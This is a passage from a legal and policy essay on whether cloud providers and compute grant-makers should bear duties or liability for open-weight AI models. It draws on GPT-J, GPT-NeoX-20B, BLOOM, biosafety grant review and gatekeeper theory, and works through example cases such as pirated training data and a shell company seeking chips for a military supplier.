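Stability made the same point to the US government in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and also argued that different companies in the supply chain may share responsibility "in different ways". Stability is right about who released version 1.5, but the problem was the training data. It had supported both the dataset and the model, so it had two opportunities to ask what the data contained. By the time Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, many other people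 had their own.

### EleutherAI's two donors

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build open versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. It works entirely in public, so anyone can watch a project or join in (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022, *EleutherAI*). It compiled The Pile, the training data at issue in the lawsuit against Nvidia.

Its first large model, GPT-J, came out in June 2021. Google supplied the compute through its TPU Research Cloud, which lends researchers Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. The model's code page, copied on Ecosyste.ms, says the project "would not have been possible" without that compute and thanks Google's staff for early access to a new kind of machine. The developers chose the data and published the weights. Google expected participants to share their research, but the programme's terms don't mention any review before release.

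VentureBeat reported that GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters (another word for weights) and trained for five weeks on 400 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²²

GPT-J was trained with about 1/700 of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a threshold at that level would not have flagged it.

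In July 2023, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that wrote convincing scam emails and was for sale on a criminal forum. Its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, which was trained on free compute from a Google research programme. Google had chosen the programme's participants and encouraged them to publish, so it was more closely connected to the model than a company renting out compute would have been. But WormGPT isn't a strong reason to blame Google, because few people in 2021 would have predicted this use from a research proposal, and by 2023 a criminal could choose from several better open-weight models.

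The cloud company CoreWeave was much more involved in EleutherAI's next model, GPT-NeoX-20B. It donated the chips, and its staff helped with the computing infrastructure. EleutherAI (2022) announced the model on 2 February and held back the public download for seven days "as a thank you to our generous compute donors". Also on 2 February, CoreWeave (2022) announced the release as a partnership and began selling access through GooseAI, its joint venture with another company. CoreWeave's press release named The Pile as the training data.

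CoreWeave knew that the developers had used The Pile, had access to the model a week before the public and could earn money from it. The paper describing The Pile had said that the dataset's books came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. No court has considered whether CoreWeave was responsible, but its position is closer to a bespoke partner's than to a charity's. A plaintiff would care more about the revenue and the dataset than about what CoreWeave charged for the compute.

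EleutherAI decided to publish the model and gives its reasons in the paper describing it, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022). It argues that researchers who study the ethics and limits of language models need access to them, and that several papers had depended on earlier open releases. It also argues that the companies and governments rich enough to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than "a random individual". EleutherAI accepts that the release could speed up research into more capable AI, but judges that the benefits outweigh this risk.

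The argument about researchers is convincing, and a donor could reasonably have accepted it. The argument about companies and governments is a weaker reason not to check anything, because criminals can still do harm even if companies can too. The model could run on two gaming graphics cards, so a great many individuals could have run it.

### BLOOM and the public supercomputer

GENCI, the national agency that allocates time on French supercomputers, faced the same decision with BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. The BigScience Workshop, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023) reproduces the project's acknowledgement, which credits GENCI with the grant and IDRIS, the computing center that operates Jean Zay, with "responsive support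 throughout the project". The training used 384 chips for nearly four months, or about 1.1 million chip-hours.

BigScience chose the data, which covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It also decided on the release and wrote the licence. The licence lets anyone download the model but forbids 13 uses, including giving medical advice, impersonating people without their consent and predicting crimes for the police. Anyone who passes on a modified version must pass on the restrictions too. CNRS, the French research agency that IDRIS is part of, publicised the release as an achievement of open science.

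By February 2024, 274 developers had published 648 variants of BLOOM, according to Stability's comments to the US government. Nobody could realistically check how everyone uses these variants, and BLOOM's licence won't stop a criminal. Still, the licence was more than Google's terms required for GPT-J, which its developers released under an ordinary open-source licence with no limits on use.

The French agencies don't appear to have made the restrictions a condition of the grant. The developers at BigScience had set up their own groups to discuss ethics, data and licensing, and a funder can't count on every applicant to do the same.

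### What four programmes ask of researchers

The table compares Google's TPU Research Cloud, Google's separate cloud credit program for academics, the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot and GENCI's allocations on Jean Zay.

| | TPU Research Cloud | Google Cloud research credits | NAIRR pilot | GENCI, Jean Zay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply? | Anyone | Faculty, postdocs and PhD students at nonprofit institutions in listed countries | US researchers and educators, including some small firms with federal grants | Academic and industrial researchers doing open research |
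| Who reviews the purpose? | Google approves applicants | Google, with any academic field eligible | Reviewers read a short proposal | Scientific committees, for large requests |
| Must researchers publish? | Yes, as papers, code, blog posts or "other means" | They should acknowledge the credits | They report on the project, and the pilot expects open research | Yes |
| Conditions on releasing a model | None specific to weights | None specific to weights | None specific to weights | None specific to weights |
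| How can the giver withdraw? | Access is temporary, and Google's ordinary terms apply | Credits expire after 365 days, and Google's ordinary terms apply | Grants are time-limited, and each supplier's rules apply | Grants are time-limited, and the center can close accounts |

All four programmes ask about the research before it starts, but none appears to ask for a safety review of the finished model.

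Google's *FAQ* for the TPU Research Cloud says participants must follow the company's AI Principles. That is the closest any of the four comes to a rule on how researchers should weigh harm. But Google can change the principles at any time. In February 2025, it rewrote them and dropped its promise not to pursue certain uses, including weapons.

Google's programme has required researchers to publish since it began, as *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* shows. This keeps subsidised research from becoming a private asset, but it also pushes nervous researchers towards releasing their models. They can meet the requirement with a paper or a blog post, without releasing any weights. Programmes could easily state this, so that nobody publishes a risky model just to meet the terms of a grant.

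Compute grants also vary too much in size for a single review procedure to suit them all. Google offers PhD students up to $1,000 in credits. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that would pay for eight H100s for about 62 hours, or roughly 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 40% utilisation. BLOOM's grant was worth about €3 million.

### How funders review hazardous biology

Governments that fund research on dangerous germs already face a similar problem. A published method for making a virus more contagious, like an open-weight model, cannot be taken back.

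American officials learned in 2011 that the end of a project is a bad time to start a review. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and the government had not decided in advance what it would do with the results. A federal advisory board asked two journals to leave out important details, but reversed its position in March 2012 after the scientists revised their papers. The journals then published both papers in full.

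Under the policy that the White House issued in May 2024, review begins when a scientist applies for federal money. The scientist has to check whether the project falls into either of two categories. Category 1 covers work on listed germs and toxins that could, for example, make them more harmful or resistant to treatment. Category 2 covers work that could make a germ capable of causing a pandemic, or make such a germ more dangerous.

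A committee at the scientist's university checks the answer, weighs the risks against the benefits and writes a plan to reduce the risks, including how the scientist will communicate the results. The funding agency has to approve the plan before the work starts, and Category 2 projects also need a higher-level review by the agency's department. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding.

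This policy is unsettled. It took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make germs more dangerous in specified ways, until a new policy was ready. The science office missed the deadline. Until a replacement takes effect, universities are working under both the 2024 policy and the stricter order.

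Reviewing a few hazardous projects before paying for them would transfer well to compute, but choosing which ones to review would be difficult. A developer often can't say what an untrained model will be able to do, whereas a biologist can name the germ and the change they expect to make. Even in biology, it has been hard to define which projects need review. An earlier US policy required special review when scientists could "reasonably" anticipate a dangerous result. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the health department had not defined this standard clearly enough, and only a few projects had gone through the review.

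A trigger for AI grants should therefore depend on facts the applicant knows. These could include whether the project will train on data about dangerous germs, whether it aims to remove a model's safeguards, and whether the researchers plan to publish the weights.

### What a proportionate review would contain

Every applicant could fill in a one-page declaration, naming the data sources, describing the model and stating whether the team plans to publish a paper, offer access through a server or release the weights. Most projects would need nothing else. A student who fine-tunes a small model to classify birdsong, for example, shouldn't have to wait for a committee to approve the project.

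Projects that meet a trigger would need a second check before release. The team would test for the danger that caused the review and compare the results with models that are already public, because a release adds little risk if equally capable models are easy to download. It would also check the data for known illegal material. Software can compare images with databases of identified abuse images, which might have caught some of the material Stanford's researchers found in LAION-5B. The reviewers could then approve the release, ask for changes or recommend offering access through a server instead of a download.

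The review would also have to cover partly trained models. EleutherAI published weights from the whole training run of GPT-NeoX-20B because researchers wanted to study how the model developed. If a team publishes its weights every week, a review in the last week would come after the earlier weights were already public.

Reviewers should have a deadline, such as ten working days, after which the team may go ahead. EleutherAI's seven-day delay shows that teams can tolerate a short pause, although that delay was a favour to donors, not for safety reasons.

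A donor may also be the wrong party to review the work it supports. Google competes with some of the people it supports, and CoreWeave had a product to launch. Researchers often depend on a company's credits and may hesitate to challenge it. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes AI in science, discloses that its authors received credits from OpenAI. Several donors could share an independent review panel, which would also spare each from hiring its own experts.

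Suppose a programme supports 1,000 projects a year. Each project's declaration takes two hours, and 50 projects also need the full review, which takes the research team 40 hours and the reviewers 20. The total is 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 hours, or $375,000 a year at $75 an hour. That averages $375 per project, which a large programme could afford.

The average doesn't show how much the burden would vary between teams. A team's 40 hours are worth $3,000, about 0.1% of BLOOM's grant but three times the largest credit that Google offers a PhD student. Volunteers would do the work unpaid. When EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B, it excused the remaining bugs by saying "we do this in our free time". A fair scheme would pay small teams for the work, or have the panel run the tests itself.

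Exempting all small grants would be cheaper, but it would also exempt the small fine-tuning runs that can strip a model's safeguards. The exemption should therefore depend on the declaration as well as the size of the grant.

Some safety work may also take little extra compute. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute, and the model resisted substantial attempts to train it on the missing material afterwards. EleutherAI now runs a programme on safety in open-weight pre-training with the nonprofit FAR.AI. A donor could offer extra compute for such filtering at the start of a project, when the filtering can still affect the weights.

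If a team ignores the panel and publishes anyway, the donor can refuse to support it again and tell other donors why. That would matter to a laboratory that needs compute every year, but much less to someone who wants to train only one model.

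## Which rule fits which provider and which harm?

The four kinds of provider need different rules. A plain rental cloud should keep good records and obey court orders, while a bespoke partner should be liable if it carelessly lets a dangerous release go ahead. A grant-maker can do most by reviewing hazardous projects before it supports them, and an overseas data center can do most by finding out who owns its large customers. These rules are based on an economic theory of when the law should make one party prevent another's wrongs.

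### Why not leave it to the developer?

Legal economists often start by asking who could have prevented a harm most cheaply. Guido Calabresi called that party the "cheapest cost avoider". With AI models, this is usually the developer, since a compute provider would have to pay to learn what the developer already knows.

But the threat of a lawsuit only works on a developer that has something to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when someone can cause more damage than they can pay for. Let x be the cost of a precaution, p(x) the chance of an accident once someone has taken it, L the loss and A the assets of whoever causes it. If A is smaller than L, and the law makes that person pay for every accident, then:

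cost to society = x + p(x) × L

cost to the person responsible = x + p(x) × A

Suppose a start-up with $20 million could cause a $1 billion disaster. Safety tests costing $50,000 would cut the chance from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The tests would reduce society's expected losses by $2 million, but they would reduce the start-up's own expected liability by only $40,000, so it would skip them.

A negligence rule works better here. If running the tests counts as reasonable care, a start-up that runs them owes no damages. The tests then save it the full $60,000 it would otherwise expect to pay, so they are worth buying. If the start-up had only $10 million in assets, the tests would save it only $30,000, and it would skip them under either rule.

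Shavell considers several remedies. Governments can require insurance, but insured companies may take even less care if insurers can't see how careful they are. A minimum level of assets would shut out small companies that could have paid for the average risk. Safety regulation works if the regulator knows what to require. The law can also extend liability to another party, which reduces risk if that party has money at stake and can control what the developer does. A large cloud company has the money, but its control over the developer varies widely between plain rental and a bespoke partnership.

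### When should someone else have to step in?

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Kraakman studied people who don't commit a wrong themselves but can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't approve false accounts. According to Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006), Kraakman thought the law should penalise these gatekeepers for cooperating only if four conditions are met. The misconduct must be serious and hard to deter with ordinary penalties. The gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to prevent it. They must be able to stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. And the law must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent customers.

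Compute providers often meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on the size of the job, because a developer has many alternatives if it needs eight chips but few if it needs 30,000. The fourth is the hardest to meet for a provider that has promised not to read its customers' files.

Kraakman also distinguished several roles a gatekeeper might play. A whistleblower tells the authorities about suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. A cloud provider that only rents out compute can act as a bouncer, and can act as a whistleblower about what appears in its records. Only a partner with engineers inside the developer's company could do much as a chaperone.

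Liability can also discourage monitoring, as explained earlier. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, describes some remedies from research on companies that are liable for their employees' wrongs. One is to make the company liable for failing to monitor reasonably. Another is to make the results of its own checks inadmissible in court, as some environmental laws do with pollution audits.

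### What happens to harmless customers?

A provider usually has to decide about a customer without knowing whether the customer is dangerous. An economic model described on the law blog The Laboratorium (2023) captures this problem for websites. The website's operator knows only the probability that a post is harmful and can leave the post up, take it down or pay to find out for certain.

Suppose a university group wants to train an open model for reading X-rays. The model would be worth $20 million to hospitals, but the group will earn nothing from it and can't pay more for compute. The provider would make $1 million in profit. It can't tell this project from a malware project, and it puts the chance of a $1 billion disaster at 1 in 500, an expected loss of $2 million. Society should want the project to go ahead, but a provider that had to pay for every disaster would refuse it. The provider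 would pay $100,000 to find out which kind of project it is, but nobody can sell it that information before training.

Lichtman and Posner, who wanted internet providers to bear some liability for computer viruses, answered this objection by arguing that when a customer's activity benefits other people, the government should subsidise it and leave the liability in place. They pointed out that cities still enforce health codes on restaurants even though restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops. This is a good answer if someone pays the subsidy. Compute grants already subsidise some researchers, though a grant-maker that feared liability might refuse the X-ray project too.

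Lichtman and Posner also accepted that the power to prevent a wrong isn't enough to justify liability. A telephone company could catch more crank callers by watching calling patterns, but doing so would invade people's privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls. Inspecting every training run to catch a few bad ones would have much the same drawbacks.

### Five questions to ask

These arguments suggest five practical questions about any provider and any harm.

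- **Can the provider detect the problem?** If not, the law can still make it act on information from others, but shouldn't punish it for failing to notice.
- **Can it stop the problem?** Suspending an account stops a training run. It does nothing about weights that the developer has already published.
- **Can the customer go elsewhere?** If so, a refusal will stop careless people more often than determined ones.
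- **Can the developer pay for the harm?** If it can, the victim has less need of another defendant.
- **What lawful use would be lost?** The more there is, the stronger the case for letting a judge or official decide whom to cut off.

*From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI in hostile operations that fall short of war, proposes similar factors for regulating providers and adds the severity of the harm. Severity matters most in deciding whether a rule should apply before or after the harm occurs, because a court can compensate an author years later but can do little for someone who has died in an epidemic.

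### How the rules compare

The last two rows of the table are proposals, and the rest are existing law.

| Rule | What triggers it | When it acts | Information needed | Who enforces it | Sanction | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright liability | Encouraging infringement, or tailoring a service to it | After infringement | The provider's intent | Copyright owners | Damages | A provider that knows and does nothing |
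| Vicarious copyright liability | Control over infringement and direct profit from it | After infringement | Contract and revenue terms | Copyright owners | Damages | Fixed-price rental |
| Copyright safe harbor | A notice or obvious signs of infringing files | While the files are in storage | Where the files are | Copyright owners | Loss of protection | Private datasets and training itself |
| AI statutes | Developing and releasing a large model | Before and after release | Training compute and test results | European Commission or state officials | Fines on the developer | Compute sellers and small models |
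| Negligence | Carelessness that causes harm | After harm | What the provider knew and could foresee | Victims | Damages | Harm that victims can't trace to the provider |
| Arms-brokering law | Arranging a deal in military goods or services | Before the deal | The item and its end user | Export authorities | Fines or prison | General-purpose models |
| US remote-access rule | A large overseas rental to a customer based or owned in certain countries | Before access | The customer's ultimate parent | Commerce Department | Fines, prison or loss of chip supply | Dangerous customers from other countries |
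| Know-your-customer rule | A large compute order | Before and during the rental | Identity, owners and size of the run | A government agency | Fines | Properly identified customers with dangerous models |
| Grant review | A hazardous project | Before the grant and before release | Data, purpose and release plan | The grant-maker | Refusal of a grant | Applicants who lie or don't need a grant |

The liability rules depend on what a particular provider did, but they mostly apply after the damage. Export and customer-checking rules can apply before training, but they give officials very little information about the model. Rules based on training compute can also go out of date as training methods improve. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could deliberately use such methods to stay below a limit, and quotes the criticism that thresholds encourage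 this "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

### A start-up trains on pirated books

Suppose a start-up pays about $8.6 million to rent 2,000 H100s for 90 days on standard terms. It trains a model on the 196,640 pirated books discussed earlier and publishes the weights. If a court found infringement and every book qualified, the minimum award would be about $147 million, but the start-up has only $20 million.

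The authors would probably get nothing from the cloud company. A contributory claim fails under *Cox* unless the company encouraged the copying or tailored its service to it, and a fixed rental price makes a vicarious claim weak. Under a know-your-customer rule, the authors' lawyers could find out who was behind the start-up if a court let them see the file. The export and arms rules don't apply to the books, and the AI statutes put their duties on the developer.

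The cloud company can stop the training run but can't see the books used in it, and the start-up could rent standard machines elsewhere. The best argument for suing the cloud company is that the start-up can't pay. Lichtman and Posner would add that even a company that can't prevent a harm may need to pay for it, so that its prices reflect the damage its business causes. But this company can't tell which customers use pirated books, so it would charge hospitals and universities for that damage too.

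A court order fits this case best. If an insider reveals the copying during the run, the authors could ask a judge to make the cloud company suspend the job, and the judge would decide whether their evidence was good enough. EU copyright law already allows orders against intermediaries that have done nothing wrong. American courts normally issue such orders only against a wrongdoer or someone acting together with one, so Congress would probably have to give them that power.

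This answer has a real drawback, because an order that arrives after the weights are published can't recall them, and some authors will go unpaid. That is easier to accept when the harm is lost money than when it is an injury. A cloud company is also badly placed to decide whether training on books is lawful while courts still disagree about it.

### A partner lets a dangerous model out

Now suppose a cloud company has built a supercomputer for one developer, takes 20% of its revenue and has two seats on a joint safety board. Tests show that the new model can write working malware. The board members from the cloud company receive the results and raise no objection. The developer publishes the weights, and criminals use the model in attacks that cause $1 billion of damage. The developer can pay only $300 million of that.

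Checking this customer's identity wouldn't help, because the cloud company already knows the customer well. Copyright and brokering law don't apply, and neither does the remote-access rule if the developer is American. The developer could be fined under the AI statutes if it broke its duties on testing or disclosure. Negligence law is the only existing rule in the table that could make the cloud company pay for this harm.

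The case for a duty is strong on all five questions. The partner could detect the danger, the developer would struggle to replace the partner, and the developer can't pay for the harm in full. The partner could also ask for a filtered service instead of a download, so lawful use of the model could continue even if this release were stopped. Because the partner's own staff read the test results, it can judge the developer's care much better than an insurer could.

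Ordinary negligence law has the two gaps noted earlier. A partner may escape liability by never reviewing anything, and victims may be unable to prove that an objection would have prevented the attacks. Legislators could close both by requiring any partner with a right to see test results to review them before release. A regulator could then fine a partner that skipped the review, without having to prove what a review would have changed. Lichtman and Posner thought that courts should be sceptical of companies that arrange their business to remain ignorant.

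Kraakman describes a stricter alternative, in which a party is liable for some of the damage regardless of fault and for more if it failed to monitor. The partner might owe 20% of the damage in any case, matching its share of revenue, and the rest only if it had been careless. In this example it would owe $200 million even after a perfect review. That would make it choose its projects more carefully, but Kraakman notes that such mixed rules cost more to administer. Negligence with a duty to review seems the better place to start.

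Companies other than the partner may also have been able to act. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a study of the lawyers, bankers and accountants who work on the same business deals, criticises earlier research for assuming that only one gatekeeper matters. A chip designer, a cloud company and a model host could each assume that another had read the test results. The law should therefore specify which of them must read the results.

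### A grant holder publishes a biological model

In the third case, a public supercomputing center gives a university laboratory eight H100s for a week. The laboratory fine-tunes an open-weight model on virology papers to help vaccine researchers, then publishes it. The model also turns out to give amateurs competent help with making a virus more contagious.

Almost no existing rule covers this training run. It uses about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below the thresholds in the AI statutes. A customer check would show that the customer is a respectable university. The EU's dual-use rules on technical assistance depend on an official warning or knowledge of a forbidden use, and the center has neither. If someone used the model to start an epidemic, the victims' losses could far exceed what the laboratory, or perhaps the center, could pay.

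The grant review described earlier works best because it is the only rule in the table that deals with the hazard in time. The virology papers and the plan to publish the weights would both trigger a safety test before release. The center would lose little lawful research, since vaccine researchers could still use the model through a controlled service.

The laboratory could easily avoid the review. Renting eight H100s at $2 an hour each costs $2,688 for a week, so someone who wanted to build a dangerous model wouldn't need a grant. But most grant holders are trying to do useful research and are more likely to overlook a danger than to create one deliberately. A reviewer can help them notice it.

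If the center ignores its own review process, a negligence claim would be a reasonable backup. Strict liability, which would make it pay for every harm, would be a mistake. Kraakman explains that strict liability is supposed to make a business charge prices that cover the harm it causes, and do less if customers won't pay those prices. Public bodies and some charities don't respond to prices in that way, so strict liability might push them to do too much or too little. A center with a fixed budget would probably give fewer grants.

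### A shell company rents for a military supplier

Suppose a Norwegian data center rents 1,500 H100s for a year to a trading company in Dubai that has no obvious staff or products. The company's registered owner is acting for a Chinese drone manufacturer, which wants to train models for the Chinese army.

The rental amounts to about 23,700,000 TPP, nearly twice the limit in the American remote-access rule. The data center needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, who the real parent is. The Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the rule that it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get round existing restrictions, and this deal fits that description.

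The other rules are much less useful here. American brokering law probably doesn't reach a Norwegian company with no American owners or staff. Copyright owners have no claim, and anyone injured by the drones would struggle to sue a company that rents out computers in Norway. AI statutes don't require the data center's operator to find out who controls the shell company.

Export control is the best rule here, as long as the data center also has to identify its customers properly. A $50,000 investigation into the Dubai company would cost about 0.2% of the contract, which is worth about $26 million. The possible fine is twice the contract's value, or about $53 million. A trading company that wants $26 million of compute and can't explain why should fail even a basic check.

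The manufacturer might get through with a better disguise, such as buying a real software company or renting 700 chips from each of two unrelated data centers. Official warnings like those in the EU's dual-use rules would reduce this risk. How much lawful use is lost depends on how the Bureau handles applications. If it refused nearly every Chinese customer, it would stop many ordinary businesses as well as this manufacturer.

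### Objections to giving providers any duty

In *The New Gatekeepers*, law professor Rory Van Loo describes how regulators make large companies inspect and punish the businesses they deal with. He warns that if governments design these arrangements badly, they will create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Compute is a worrying example because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with some of the developers they would be policing. A provider could call a rival's project risky, or turn down unpopular research to avoid trouble.

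The best approach is for the provider to report facts and an official to make the decision, with a right of appeal. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a similar plan in which lawyers and accountants would meet their duty just by reporting suspicions. This is slower than letting providers act alone. But providers would have power over customers even if they had no duties, since AWS can already end a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

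The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objects to gatekeeping duties because they make companies monitor or restrict what people do online. CDT's *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) was mainly about websites and internet providers, but its privacy concern also applies to training data. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* attributes the privacy criticism of customer checks mentioned earlier to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Both objections are much stronger against reading customers' files than against using bills and ownership records.

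New duties could also help the biggest cloud companies, which can afford lawyers that small competitors can't. Heim and colleagues expect a limited effect on competition if the rules cover only customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That seems right, since a cloud company with annual sales of $10 million can't host such a project. They also want the rules to cover a cloud company's own use of its machines. Otherwise Google would have to report an outside developer's training run but not an equally large one of its own.

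CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that liability for users' actions discourages investment. Spier and Van Loo (2025) reject the economic case for fully shielding online platforms from liability, partly because many wrongdoers can't pay and much of the harm falls on people who don't use the platform. Both points apply to open-weight models. But neither point shows that a provider can identify the dangerous customer, so they support liability for a well-informed partner much more than for a rental cloud.

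The hardest objection to answer is that customers will leave. In Kraakman's account, gatekeeping fails if wrongdoers can find another gatekeeper, and Heim and colleagues accept that their plan depends on many countries adopting it. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of AI policy and finds strong benefits from international cooperation on compute providers. Even with such cooperation, customers with small jobs could move easily.

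### Could the law leave providers out?

The developer can always act before a model's release, and a regulator with the right powers can order it to, so supporters of provider duties overstate their case when they argue that only the provider can. But a regulator first has to know that the project exists, and Heim and colleagues point out that governments often rely on what AI companies report about themselves. A provider is an independent source of information, and it can stop a training run even if the developer refuses to.

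This argument is stronger for open-weight models. *From Compute to Coercion* observes that liability usually comes only after a model has been deployed and caused harm, when a court can award money but can't recover the weights. If providers had no duties at all, an official who learned of a dangerous training run might have to find the developer, perhaps in another country, and persuade a court there to intervene before the run ended.

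The argument is good when a training run needs thousands of chips or when someone has warned the provider. It is weak for the $2,688 fine-tuning job, because the provider can't distinguish that job from thousands of others and the customer could repeat it on another company's machines the next day.
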